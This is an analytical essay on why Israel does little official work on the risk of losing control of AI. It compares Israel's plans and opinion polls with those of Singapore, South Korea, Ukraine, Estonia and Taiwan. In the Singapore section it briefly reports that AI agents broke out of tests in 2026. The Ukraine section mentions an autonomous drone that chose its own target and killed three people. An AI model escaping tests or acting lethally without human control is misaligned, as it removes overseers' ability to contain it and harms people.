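*Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft that the Innovation Authority issued for industry comments in April, is the clearest statement of what the industry's official backers fear. It addresses how Israel can stay among the few countries leading in AI, and recommends competing where skill and speed matter more than size. It proposes focusing on AI applications, the chips and software that AI runs on, and "physical AI" such as robots and autonomous vehicles, and forming alliances that guarantee access to foreign technology.

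The main danger the draft describes is that Israel will lose its position. The United States and China have far more money, data and computing power. AI agents could replace, at almost no cost, the business software that Israeli companies sell, and reduce demand for programmers. Start-ups may wait up to six months for processors, Israel is short of about 2,400 AI experts, and regulation could be too strict or too vague.

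The draft discusses AI that can reason, plan and act on its own at or beyond human level, but does not list loss of control among the risks. It says that Israel "does not have, and will not have, a competitive advantage" in building such systems, and that Israeli companies should turn any breakthrough from Silicon Valley or China into products.

The draft calls physical AI a safe bet because the investment would pay off "under any plausible technological scenario". It considers two scenarios. In one, human-level AI arrives soon and needs sensors, chips and robots to act in the world. In the other, human-level AI is delayed and physical AI becomes more important. The draft does not consider a third scenario, in which human-level AI arrives and people cannot control it. Giving such an AI more ways to act in the world could make matters worse.

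The draft also calls for most Israeli technology companies to build their products around AI. The user of such a product sets a goal, and the system works out how to reach it, sometimes autonomously. Its developers have not fully defined how it will behave. Warnings about loss of control are based on these same features. Under the draft, people would supervise and control these systems, but it does not discuss whether they will always be able to.

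The draft covers safety in narrower forms, including certification for robots and autonomous vehicles and a research consortium on the reliability of AI models. It says that Israel has taken part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and mentions safety research as work that foreign companies could do in Israel. It also cites Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up to build superintelligence safely, to show that a frontier AI company worth $32 billion can operate in Israel, but does not discuss why its founders thought safety needed a separate company.

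The draft calls on the government to provide cheaper computing power, access to public data and grants for start-ups, to speed up visas for experts, and to seek the best available terms for importing American chips. It also proposes a physical AI institute that would help move military technology into civilian products. It calls for regulation that protects public safety but stays close to the American and British approach, on the grounds that much stricter rules would drive companies away. It does not propose a body to test frontier AI.

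Part of the draft's case for light regulation is weak. It blames regulation for low use of AI in the European Union, where 20% of companies use it. But the Israel Democracy Institute's *Business Adoption of AI in Israel* found that 28% of Israeli businesses were using AI in mid-2025, compared with 41% in Germany, which is in the EU. The surveys used different methods, but even after a rough correction, which reduces the German figure to 31%, light regulation had not put Israel ahead of Germany.

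The agency produced more than 60 pages on AI during the month of the ceasefire with Iran, so it does not seem to have lacked the capacity to consider AI's dangers. But its job is to promote industry, and a similar agency in a peaceful country might well have left out loss of control too. When Israeli policy experts do blame the war, they blame it for slowing the pursuit of AI. Eugene Kandel, chair of the policy institute RISE Israel, told Sherman in *Israel playing catch-up in AI after two years of war* that political paralysis and war had made the country "arrive late" to preparing for AI.

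### What technology workers worry about

In November 2025, during the lull after the second Gaza ceasefire, the Innovation Authority and the Brookdale Institute published a survey of more than 500 high-tech employees. According to *New Survey Reveals High-Tech Employees Use AI as Part of Regular Workflow* (2025), 95% used AI regularly and 78% used it every day. Most (68%) saw AI as an opportunity for their careers, while 27% saw it as a threat.

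In the periphery, Israel's outlying regions, 40% were significantly concerned about what technological change would do to their jobs, compared with 24% in the centre. The figure was 39% among employees without a degree and 26.5% among those with one. Even after two years of war, Israelis can evidently worry about AI when it threatens something close to them.

The regional gap is also a rough test of whether war crowds out other worries. Employees in the south and north, where much of the rocket fire from Gaza and Lebanon fell, were more worried about AI, although crowding out would be expected to make them less worried. A simpler explanation for the gap is that someone who loses a technology job far from Tel Aviv has fewer other employers to turn to. That could hide a modest effect of the war, and the published results do not include the number of people sampled in each region.

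The survey is weak evidence about Israelis in general, since 98% of the respondents were secular, educated Jews. It also covered careers, so a worker who feared that AI might escape human control but expected a promotion from using it would have counted as an optimist.

### Does economic interest explain low concern?

A large technology industry does not prevent widespread public concern about AI, which is a problem for the economic explanation. The United States has the world's leading AI companies, yet about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the 2025 Pew survey that found Israelis unusually enthusiastic.

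The technology sector's size relative to the economy might matter more than its absolute size. *The Contribution of Israel's High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience and Macroeconomic Performance* puts high-tech's share of Israel's economy in 2023 at twice the American share and more than 2.5 times that of leading European economies such as Sweden and the Netherlands. Americans can therefore regard AI as Silicon Valley's business more easily than Israelis can regard it as Tel Aviv's. But if relative size had a strong and steady effect, Americans should be less concerned than people in countries with smaller technology sectors, whereas their concern was well above Pew's international median. Israel could still be a special case because its dependence is so much greater, but one country is not enough to show that.

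Gillespie and colleagues found that Israelis were almost as worried about AI as the international average in 2022, before the war. If economic interest kept worry low, they should have been unusually relaxed about AI even then. They later rated AI's benefits highly, which suggests that economic interest explains their hopes for AI better than it explains any lack of fear.

Personal income can explain only a little of the public's enthusiasm, because most Israelis do not work in technology. If technology workers made up 17% of Pew's Israeli respondents, the widest estimate of their share of employees, and were twice as likely as everyone else to be mainly excited about AI, the share among other Israelis would be about 25%. That is lower than the national 29% but still far above the median of 16%. Relatives and suppliers of technology workers also benefit, but the effect on them is probably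 weaker.

Income could matter more for differences within Israel. Few Arab citizens work in high-tech, so they have less to gain from its success, and they are much more worried about AI than Jews are. Distrust of the authorities could also explain this gap.

Familiarity with AI is another possible influence. Israel ranked first in use of Anthropic's model Claude relative to its working-age population, according to Ynetnews' *Israel's high-tech R&D jobs fall for first time, raising brain drain fears*. In the survey of technology workers, senior employees used AI less and worried more about their jobs. But employees in technical roles felt more threatened than those in other roles, even though many of them already used AI to write code, perhaps because they knew how much of their work it could do. Regular use might also reduce fear of losing control of AI, because it can make AI seem harmless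 without teaching people what a far more capable system would do.

Economic interest explains official behaviour better than public opinion. Ministers and agencies are responsible for growth and tax revenue, and they treated AI mainly as an opportunity before, during and after the fighting. They can do this without believing that AI is safe, as long as they believe another department or country will deal with the danger.

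### Data that could separate the causes

To separate these influences from war, researchers would need to ask Israelis directly about loss of control over AI and about jobs in separate questions. Comparing technology workers with people of similar age and education in other industries would show how much personal income matters. The 2026 layoffs offer another test, because people who have lost technology jobs have less reason to defend AI but may know it just as well. To isolate familiarity, researchers could give several months of AI training and access to a random selection of people who rarely use it, and see whether their fear of losing control changed more than that of people who got neither.

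The effect of the sector's relative size is harder to measure because no other country depends on technology as much as Israel. Researchers could ask the same question in many countries and compare the answers with each country's technology share, but they would also have to account for trust in government and for war.

Reserve duty could provide the best test of whether war itself displaces worry about AI. Researchers could question the same technology workers before, during and after a call-up, along with colleagues who stayed at work. If war displaces worry, the reservists' worry should fall while they serve and recover afterwards. If economic interest keeps their worry low, it should hardly change, because most will return to the same employer and profession.

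## Other states under threat compared with Israel

If danger from enemies keeps loss of control of AI out of a country's politics, it should do so outside Israel too. Singapore, Taiwan and Estonia are small, technologically advanced states with much larger neighbours. South Korea and Ukraine are bigger but under more direct threat. South Korea has had an armistice with North Korea since 1953 but no peace treaty, and Ukraine is still fighting Russia's invasion. If the simplest version of the crowding-out argument is right, the government of Ukraine, which is at war, would do the least about AI risk, and the government of Singapore, which is at peace, would do the most.

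Signatures on international statements allow a rough comparison of governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland on 21 September, asks for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. Singapore and Estonia were among the 20, but Israel, South Korea and Ukraine were not. The call stayed open for signature, and two more countries had apparently joined by late October, so not having signed does not prove that a government refused.

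Nine governments signed a second text in Paris on 9 November, the day Askal warned in Tel Aviv about dependence on foreign AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and lists loss of control among the risks. None of the states compared here signed it, including Singapore, which has done more official work on loss of control than most countries its size. Signatures are therefore an imperfect measure of concern.

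In the table, "not assessed" means that this comparison did not cover the item, though data may exist. The figures for public concern in Israel and South Korea are the shares of respondents who told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| State | Military threat | Conscription | Technology in the economy | Public concern about AI | Official work on frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
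| Israel | Recent wars with Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran | Men and women, with wide exemptions | High-tech is 18% of output | 21% | No AI safety institute |
| Singapore | Much larger neighbours, but no war | Men, two years | Large electronics and digital industries; share not assessed | Not in Pew's survey; national polls not assessed | Safety institute; research agenda covering loss of control; signed the September call |
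| Taiwan | China claims the island and has not ruled out force | Men, one year | Makes most of the world's most advanced chips; share not assessed | Not in Pew's survey; national polls not assessed | Not assessed |
| Estonia | Russia, across a shared border | Men, up to about a year | Strong in digital services; share not assessed | Not in Pew's survey; national polls not assessed | Signed the September call; national work not assessed |
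| South Korea | North Korea | Men, 18 months or more | Major exporter of chips and electronics; share not assessed | 16% | Safety institute; AI Basic Act |
| Ukraine | Russian invasion | Men, through wartime mobilisation | Software and drone industries; share not assessed | 30% of employees fear for their jobs; loss of control not assessed | President's warnings about AI in weapons; the rest not assessed |

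### Singapore's work on loss of control

Singapore is at peace but takes defence very seriously. Israeli officers helped it build its army in the 1960s, and men still serve for two years and then join the reserves. Because Singapore has not fought wars like Israel's, comparing the two countries can help separate the effect of a security-minded state on concern about AI risk from the effect of fighting.

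The Singaporean government's AI Safety Institute is based in the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Its first four areas of work were testing, the safe design and deployment of models, checks on AI-made content, and governance. It also gives scientific advice to the officials who write Singapore's AI rules, a role that no Israeli body has for frontier AI.

On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Eight scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, wrote the first draft and revised it after several rounds of comments. Tegmark had discussed AI safety with Netanyahu 19 months earlier. In Singapore he worked with two civil servants from the government's media and technology regulator,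 who were among the document's five writing coordinators. The contributors also included staff of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, OpenAI, Anthropic and leading Chinese universities, all taking part as individuals.

The Consensus divides safety research into three areas: assessing how likely and how severe a harm is, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring those systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong. Loss of control has its own section under risk assessment. The glossary defines superintelligence and describes AI agents that make plans and act on them with "little to no human oversight". A government agency helped write the document, which treats losing control of AI as an ordinary research problem, in the same list as benchmarks and audits.

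The document covers technical research, not policy, so it doesn't commit any government to restrictions. It also doesn't include Singapore's own spending on the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), published in July, kept a section on assessing loss-of-control risk and added a guide to research priorities by policy area.

Singapore's reasons for supporting AI safety research are largely economic. The 2025 Consensus argues that such research helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation, because it prevents a public backlash. At an international AI summit, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, similarly called trust the foundation of widespread adoption and gave bias and loss of control as examples of what makes people distrust AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new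 AI governance initiatives*. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) reports that in May 2026 she announced a strategy with nine national AI missions and a plan to make Singapore a world centre for testing AI agents. The same package included revised safety research priorities.

Singapore's example weakens the economic explanation for Israel's silence. Both countries want to sell and use more AI, and Israel's plans mostly treat that as a reason to move quickly. Singapore's ministers have concluded that a country can also earn money and influence by testing AI. Like Israel, Singapore has no leading frontier developer, but that has not stopped them.

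Prestige probably matters too. Teo called it "an honour" to host such a dialogue when she opened the 2026 safety conference (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). A small state with good relations with Washington and Beijing can gain standing by bringing their scientists together. Israel would have found this harder during the Gaza war, when many governments were criticising its conduct.

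Singapore's leaders spoke more directly about AI risk after AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as writing that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026) reports Teo's view that AI may eventually need a safety system like civil aviation's. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that in early October her ministry was considering tighter safeguards for high-risk uses as systems became more autonomous, although nobody had reported an attack by an unsupervised AI agent on a Singaporean agency.

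At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Wong drew on the comparison with aviation to propose an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes, but governments get most of what they know about the safety of frontier models from the companies that make them. Under the plan described in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), willing countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then exchange reports securely and see what worked before building anything larger.

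Much of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's published testing is more modest. One project with South Korea's safety institute examined whether AI agents could do routine office tasks without leaking data, and in a contest, participants from 14 countries looked for similar leaks in chat applications (Singapore AISI). Any business that uses AI faces these problems, but a team that can check whether an agent stays within its instructions has some of the skills needed to study loss of control.

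Singapore shows that a state can organise itself around defence, depend on technology and still work on the risk of losing control of AI. This is evidence against the idea that a security mindset alone explains Israel's neglect of that risk. Singapore has not been fighting a war, however, so its example doesn't count against the idea that war crowds out such work. Supporters of that idea could even cite Singapore as an example of what peace makes possible.

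### South Korea's institute and AI law

South Korea faces a more immediate danger. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and the North has nuclear weapons. The city nonetheless hosted the May 2024 summit where leading AI companies made their Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the government opened an AI Safety Institute that November. The institute's staff contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists the institute among its contributors.

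South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Much of the law promotes the AI industry, but it also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. This duty is general, so it can help prevent loss of control over AI only if officials and companies count that among the risks.

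South Korea's parliament passed its AI law three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and after impeaching him on 14 December. This was one of the worst constitutional crises in the country's democratic history. Legislators had done most of the drafting beforehand, which made the final vote easier. Still, a political emergency on top of a permanent military threat did not keep AI off the agenda. This makes Israel's judicial crisis and wars less convincing as a full explanation for the absence of similar work there.

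South Korea, however, mostly faces a standing threat, and people can get used to a danger that has lasted seventy years. Unlike Israel, it did not have reservists away at the front for months or officials who had to rebuild towns and negotiate for hostages. It also has large technology companies that build their own AI models, so its government has more to regulate than Israel's does.

### Ukraine's warnings about AI in weapons

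Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, warned about AI at the UN General Assembly in two successive years, even though Ukraine ought to be the clearest case of war crowding out concern about AI. In September 2025 he said the world was living through the most destructive arms race in history because it now included AI (UN News, 2025). He predicted that drones would soon attack people and infrastructure with no human involved, "except the few who control AI systems", and called for global rules on AI in weapons (OPB, *Ukraine’s Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race*, 2025).

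He went further a year later, when the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA reported on 23 September 2026 that he wanted the war to end before AI began to decide what happened on the battlefield, which he thought could happen in 2027. He also called for slowing the development of lethal weapons. The danger was no longer remote for Ukrainians, and the site carried a New York Times report of a drone that had chosen its own target and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

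Zelensky raised the danger of AI because of the war, much as people during the pandemic paid more attention to the problems that the virus made worse. His warnings also show how war can narrow the subject. He was describing weapons that pick targets, and in 2025 he still assumed that a few people would control them. Netanyahu had spoken from the same podium two weeks before Israel went to war, and his warning was closer to loss of control than either of Zelensky's because he described machines that might control humans in general.

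Zelensky also had a practical reason to give these warnings, since they strengthen his case for ending the invasion and for arming Ukraine until then. His army relies heavily on drones and has a strong incentive to give them more autonomy, which makes them harder to jam. A leader in that position can sincerely want international limits and still be unable to slow the development of these weapons alone.

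Four years into the invasion, many Ukrainians still think about problems other than the war, though some of those problems may be consequences of it. In February 2026 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked people to name the country's main problems in their own words. The war came up in 65% of answers, and 53% named it first, but about a third of respondents did not mention it (Interfax-Ukraine's *65% of Ukrainians consider the war one among main challenges* (2026)). An open question like this measures attention better than a list does, because people have to think of the problems themselves.

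Ukrainians' views on AI are less clear. Rating Group, a Ukrainian polling organisation, found in 2025 that 30% of employees worried that AI would replace their jobs and 69% did not. Those figures do not measure fear of losing control of the technology. About 90% of Ukrainians know of AI, but 63% do not use it, according to Kravchenko, in *Survey*. If Ukrainians turned out to worry little about frontier AI, unfamiliarity could be one reason. It would be a poor explanation for any similar lack of worry in Israel, whose people are among the heaviest users of AI.

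### Estonia and Taiwan

The threat from Russia evidently did not make several European governments think that AI safety could wait. Estonia borders Russia, and in his 2025 speech Zelensky mentioned recent Russian incursions by drones and fighter jets into Poland and Estonia. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, signed the September 2026 call, as did the presidents of Latvia, which also borders Russia, and Moldova, where Russia keeps troops in a breakaway region. Finland and Norway, the two countries that led the initiative, also border Russia.

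Signing a statement takes little effort, but Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation, which includes Estonia, in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the region's ministers also adopted a statement on digital sovereignty, which addressed overreliance on a few technology providers. The ministers thus shared Askal's fear of dependence without treating it as a substitute for concern about frontier AI. As a member of the European Union, Estonia can also leave much of the regulation of the most capable models to Brussels, whereas Israel has no such body to rely on.

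Taiwan's absence from these statements means very little, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and it is not a member of the United Nations. One of the three requests in the September call is addressed to UN members.

Taiwan's chip industry makes it an especially useful case for testing security reframing. Some Taiwanese argue that the world's dependence on their chips discourages China from attacking, an idea they call the "silicon shield". The AI boom has increased that dependence, so people who hold this view have both a military and a financial reason to want the boom to continue. If Taiwanese leaders still warned of losing control of AI, that would suggest a security motive is less powerful. If they spoke only of invasion and chips, the pattern would match Israel's, but it could equally reflect the industry's profits. Neither result can count as evidence about Israel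 without a study of Taiwanese speeches, laws and polls.

### Pew's figures for other threatened countries

Public opinion is easier to compare when the same pollster asked the same question. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) covered South Korea but not Singapore, Taiwan, Estonia or Ukraine. It also covered India, as well as Greece and Turkey, which have conscription and a long military rivalry with each other. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column leaves out people who gave no answer.

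| Country | Mainly excited | Mainly concerned | Both equally | No answer | Mainly concerned, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22 | 16 | 61 | 1 | 16 |
| India | 16 | 19 | 39 | 26 | 26 |
| Israel | 29 | 21 | 34 | 16 | 25 |
| Turkey | 19 | 26 | 35 | 20 | 33 |
| Greece | 10 | 47 | 39 | 3 | 48 |

South Korea, India, Israel, Nigeria and Turkey had the five smallest shares of mainly concerned people among the 25 countries surveyed. All five have a hostile neighbour or an armed insurgency, which at first sight supports crowding out. But in four of them, all surveyed face to face, between 16% and 26% of people did not answer, far more than in most other countries. Among those who did answer, about 30% of Nigerians and 33% of Turks were mainly concerned, slightly more than in Japan (28%) or Germany (29%). With non-answers excluded, only South Korea, Israel and India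 have unusually low figures.

Only 16% of South Koreans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, but six in ten said they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in the survey. Together, 77% were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 55% in Israel.

Greece is the strongest counterexample to the idea that military danger keeps worry about AI low. Greeks were about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI, and nearly twice as likely as Turks. Greece has conscription and a long-standing rivalry with Turkey, so these conditions alone clearly do not make people indifferent to AI. But Greece was not at war, so it is possible that only active fighting has this effect.

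Greece and Israel are also similar in familiarity with AI, with 34% of Greeks and 36% of Israelis having heard a lot about it. They differ much more in trust in the authorities. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 72% of Israelis, 60% of Turks and 89% of Indians. Across the 24 countries outside the United States, those with more of this trust tend to have a smaller share of mainly concerned people (the correlation is about −0.5). Poushter and colleagues found a similar link among individuals in Israel and elsewhere. South Korea is an exception, with average trust (55%) and the lowest concern of all.

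India shows that concern about AI can be low without a war. In early 2025 it had tense relations with Pakistan and China, but its army was made up of volunteers and most Indians lived far from any front. More than a third had heard nothing about AI, and another fifth could not or would not say whether they had. Many Indians had therefore never had the chance to worry about AI, and those who knew about it lived in a country that people generally trusted to manage it. When non-answers are excluded, levels of concern in India and Israel are within a percentage point of each other, though the reasons may have little in common.

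Other polls are not a close substitute for the populations that Pew missed. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Singapore. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries. This figure combines all 15 countries, so it does not show what Singaporeans think. The survey does show that some pollsters, unlike INSS, now offer AI as an option when they ask about the biggest threats.

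### Public worry and government action

Government action on AI does not always match public concern. South Koreans were the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI, yet their government has an AI safety institute and an AI law. Greeks were among the most concerned, but Greece was not an original signatory of the September call. Turkey's foreign minister signed it, as did the European Commission's president, whose signature may have made a separate Greek one seem less necessary.

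The United States has no enemy at its border, and half its people were mainly concerned about AI. On 22 September 2026, the day after Finland published the call, Donald Trump repeated at the United Nations his claim that warnings about AI safety were a hoax. He said the United States was leading China and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. Israel's AI plans show the same fear of falling behind, but war has not drawn the American public's worry away from AI.

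Low public concern is a weak explanation for Israel's lack of official work on loss of control of AI. Singapore's programme appears to have come from ministers, civil servants and scientists who saw an advantage in it, and a handful of such people could start one in Israel without waiting for voters. An end to the fighting might therefore not change what the Israeli government does, even if it made Israelis more worried about AI.

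### Why six states cannot isolate war

Singapore and South Korea show that a state under threat can work on loss of control, but neither was fighting a war when it set up its institute, so they don't show whether a state at war can do the same. Among the six states, only Israel and Ukraine have recently fought major wars. If Ukraine also has no programme for frontier AI risk, war could explain both cases, but Ukraine might instead lack one because it is much poorer than Israel and has fewer AI specialists to spare.

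Each of the other states also differs from Israel in several ways at once. Singapore has been at peace while Israel has been at war, but one party has also governed Singapore since 1959, and its ministers can plan for decades without expecting to lose an election. South Korea has its own large AI developers, and Estonia belongs to the European Union. With only six states and at least that many possible causes, several explanations fit the table equally well. Conscription cannot explain the differences, because all six states have it.

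The choice of states also affects the answer. Singapore is in the comparison partly because it works on loss of control over AI, so it was bound to be a counterexample. A fairer sample would include every country that faces a serious military threat, whatever its record on AI, and similar countries that face no such threat.

Following one country over time would avoid many of these problems, since its institutions and industries change more slowly than its security. A lasting ceasefire in Ukraine would allow such a test. During the war, the Kyiv institute could ask its open question about the country's main problems and a new one about losing control of AI, then repeat both after the ceasefire. If war displaces worry about AI, Ukrainians' fear of losing control of it should rise more after the ceasefire than such fear does in neighbouring countries such as Poland over the same months.
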